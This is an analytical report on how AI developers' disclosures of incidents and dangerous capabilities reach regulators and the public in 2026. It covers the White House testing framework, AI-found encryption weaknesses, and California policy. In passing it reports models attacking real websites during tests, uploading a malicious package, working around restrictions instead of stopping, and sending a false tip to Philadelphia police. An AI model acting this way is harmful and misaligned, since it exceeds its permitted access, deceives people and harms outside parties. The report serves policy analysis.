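The EU AI Office may know more than California's officials do. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The office could therefore have received reports of breaches that California's definition leaves out. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. But there seems to be no public account of how many reports the AI Office has received or what it did with them, so any reports have not yet helped outsiders judge the risk.

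### The White House's unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

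The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration still had not published the framework as concern about AI threats grew.

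Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued to enforce the request, according to Allen (2026), who writes on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by how quickly the government responded but found that almost nobody yet knew what the framework contained.

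The nonprofit then narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse
- the names of the framework's "trusted partners"
- the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

On October 30, the government refused all four. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

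Officials relied on three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged internal documents. The exemption for classified information is reasonable for part of the framework, because a list of the abilities that worry the government, with the score at which it would object to a release, could help a hostile state or a developer trying to pass the tests. Companies may also share more with officials who keep secrets. It is much harder to see how an attacker could use the framework's legal basis. The government can argue that lawyers' advice is privileged, but the public then has no way to check whether officials have the powers they are using.

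Lawmakers and regulators do seem to be using some disclosures. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. It says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which it does not name, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Lawfare had similarly concluded in October that a licensing system existed in practice. Its evidence included the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic and OpenAI's agreement, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

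If these accounts are right, officials are learning a good deal about frontier models and acting on it. Customers can't benefit directly because they don't know which models the government examined, what it looked for, or what it asked the developer to change. A bank might assume that any model on sale had passed a federal check, or that a voluntary scheme had checked nothing, and it has no document it could use to check either assumption.

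### Cryptography: officials first, the public months later

The most important private disclosure of 2026 concerned encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The talks had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies did so.

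On December 2, the NSA publicly urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA (2026) cited "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed and that affect some systems in use, but it did not name the companies or describe the discoveries. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

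Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards. They were moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep the models they sell from helping develop new attacks. They did not disclose their methods or the names of the affected algorithms.

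There is a good case for this order of events, because publishing a method before people can replace the vulnerable encryption would help attackers. Security researchers routinely warn those who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. Anthropic also publishes such work when nobody is at risk. In July it described two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), explaining that they did not affect any system in use.

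The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. They may have a sound reason, since rivals could use the dates to infer how fast the companies' models were improving. The NSA presumably knows the dates and could confirm, without publishing them, that the companies acted quickly.

Some businesses also learned more than others. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he couldn't yet give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks with other early reactions. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because the company can protect millions of websites at once. An ordinary bank got the NSA's general advice to list where it uses older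 encryption, assess the risk and start replacing that encryption. The advice is enough to begin work, but it doesn't identify which system to fix first. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November would not have known about the talks.

### Anthropic's test and website incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all from the same outside partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and another model uploaded a malicious package. Anthropic said it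 had notified everyone affected.

On October 9, Anthropic reported a different group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

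In one of these incidents, in July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

| | Weaknesses in cryptography | False tip in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
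| When it happened | Dates withheld; talks with officials began in summer 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who heard first | NSA and Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Philadelphia police, about two months later |
| When the public heard | December 2 from the NSA; December 5 from the companies | October 2026 |
| What the companies told the public, including customers | No immediate threat; they are replacing their own encryption and strengthening safeguards | Claude had acted on real websites with minimal impact; internal tests no longer have live internet access |
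| Official response | NSA urged faster replacement of older encryption | Police criticised the delay |

A simpler explanation than incentives for at least part of the delay is that some problems are harder to notice. A researcher who finds a mathematical weakness knows about it at once, while a stray message from a test may sit unnoticed in an archive. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts when it looked for the break-ins. A cynic could still explain the difference by the companies' incentives, since a company looks capable and responsible when it finds a flaw in everyone's encryption but careless when its model lies to the police.

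Reporting deadlines don't solve slow detection. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one has not missed it. The false tip would not have counted as an incident anyway because it injured nobody. OpenAI has proposed a monitoring rule in California that would address slow detection more directly.

Anthropic published its accounts, but there is no sign that it wrote to subscribers individually, and in October its consumer terms were still dated 2025. A business that lets Claude browse the web would have found the October report more useful than most of a system card, because the report described what the model did when it met an obstacle on a real website.

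### Decisions that officials tied to a disclosure

A decision that follows a disclosure may have had another cause. Evidence that the disclosure informed the decision is stronger if officials cite the disclosure as their reason, and stronger still if they also change their approach.

The cryptography announcement meets both tests. The NSA cited the companies' discoveries in its December 2 advice, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The disclosure affected the policy's pace more than its direction, since the NSA had been telling these networks to prepare for post-quantum encryption since 2022.

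British officials drew a different conclusion from the same discovery. The country's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems must move by the end of 2030. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, used the news to insist that these deadlines "aren't optional" and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

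California's change of direction is clearer. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Two years later he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules and revived the "kill switch" idea (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The preamble to his order refers to "revelations" about people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products, and about AI agents defeating companies' security (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

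The resulting proposals came out on November 18. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing at every stage, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) again cites dozens of recent escapes and break-ins as a reason. Many of these became public because the developers described them, so their voluntary announcements probably helped change the governor's position.

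Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had alarmed the public ten days before the September order, was another source of pressure. Politicians often cite recent news to support what they already wanted to do. Newsom's earlier veto makes that less likely here but doesn't rule it out. Confidential reports may also have contributed, because the state consulted the Office of Emergency Services about the proposals. One recommendation was to expand incident reporting, which suggests that the existing rules were not producing enough of it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to the plan.

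System cards have influenced legislation less directly. After the 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI. In the report, published in June 2025, they cited developers' own reporting as evidence that models were becoming more dangerous, including by helping novices with weapons. In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced amendments based on their recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An Assembly committee then made further changes based on the same report, such as requiring developers to disclose when a model passed a threshold for dangerous abilities, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

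There is thus a documented path from system cards to a state law, through a group of academics. But the group had already recommended more transparency in a draft that March, before some of the most worrying cards appeared, so the cards strengthened an existing case.

### Decisions that only followed one

Other decisions came soon after a disclosure, but there is no good evidence that the two were connected. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and told customers about the models' cybersecurity abilities. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that industry discussion had focused on those models, but the agencies named no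 company. The agencies also have their own secret sources, so they might have issued the same warning if Anthropic had published nothing.

Similarly, the Commerce Department's order against the same two models followed Anthropic's warning closely, but the department never explained its security concerns. VandeHei believes that the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on superintelligence. Clayton oversees the NSA, so VandeHei may be right, but he is inferring the influence from Clayton's job.

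Warnings to Congress have produced little lasting law. Altman and Amodei testified to Senate committees in 2023, and Amodei warned of biological attacks. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill. Lawmakers had heard the warning directly from the industry's leaders, so a lack of disclosure can't explain why they didn't act.

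Nobody seems to have surveyed legislators or their staff about whether they read system cards. Research on other subjects suggests officials can respond to evidence if someone presents it to them. In an experiment in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited some mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the chance that a municipality adopted the letters by 10 percentage points.

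Reminder letters are cheap and nobody lobbies against them, so this experiment may overstate how strongly lawmakers would respond to a system card. The experiment fits the cryptography case fairly well, because the NSA learned of a specific weakness that its own experts could assess, and a replacement, the post-quantum standards, was already available. A senator who reads that AI might end humanity has no comparable solution to recommend.

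### Public warnings and lobbying

Lawmakers also hear from the companies' lobbyists, whose requests may be quite different from the chief executive's public statements. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 two years later. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

A company can sincerely warn about AI's dangers and still oppose a safety bill. OpenAI, for example, has broadly argued that one national law would deal with the danger better than fifty state laws. A fairer test of sincerity is whether companies resisted the particular rules that addressed the dangers they described.

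The AI industry as a whole has a poor record of informing lawmakers in California. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. Among other changes, they dropped a requirement to publish assessments of the risks from internal use. Such an assessment might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack the following July, but lawmakers could have learned from it how confident OpenAI was in its containment. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits, though these would have started too late to help.

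The committee had also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in an emergency. The final law does not require this, and the state returned to the idea only after the summer's incidents. Winshell's account does not show which company asked for each deletion, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for all of them.

OpenAI had changed its position by August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Tougher rules were already likely, and a company might reasonably have preferred to help write them. Days later, OpenAI admitted in a report on the attack that it could have reacted sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also describes a letter from that week in which AI companies predicted more frequent and complicated cyberattacks, and reports that the summer's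 breaches had led some government leaders to renew their calls for limits. By then, OpenAI's requests to California matched its public warnings more closely than they had a year earlier.

Political donations complicate the comparison. In 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state AI rules and favours a single national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic's spending matches its warnings more closely, although the rules it supports could also burden its competitors.

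Officials can't easily check such claims from the lobbying records. The reports that federal law requires list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took or which clauses it wanted removed. A senator who hears a chief executive warn about biological weapons would have to ask directly what the company's lobbyists have said about the bill.
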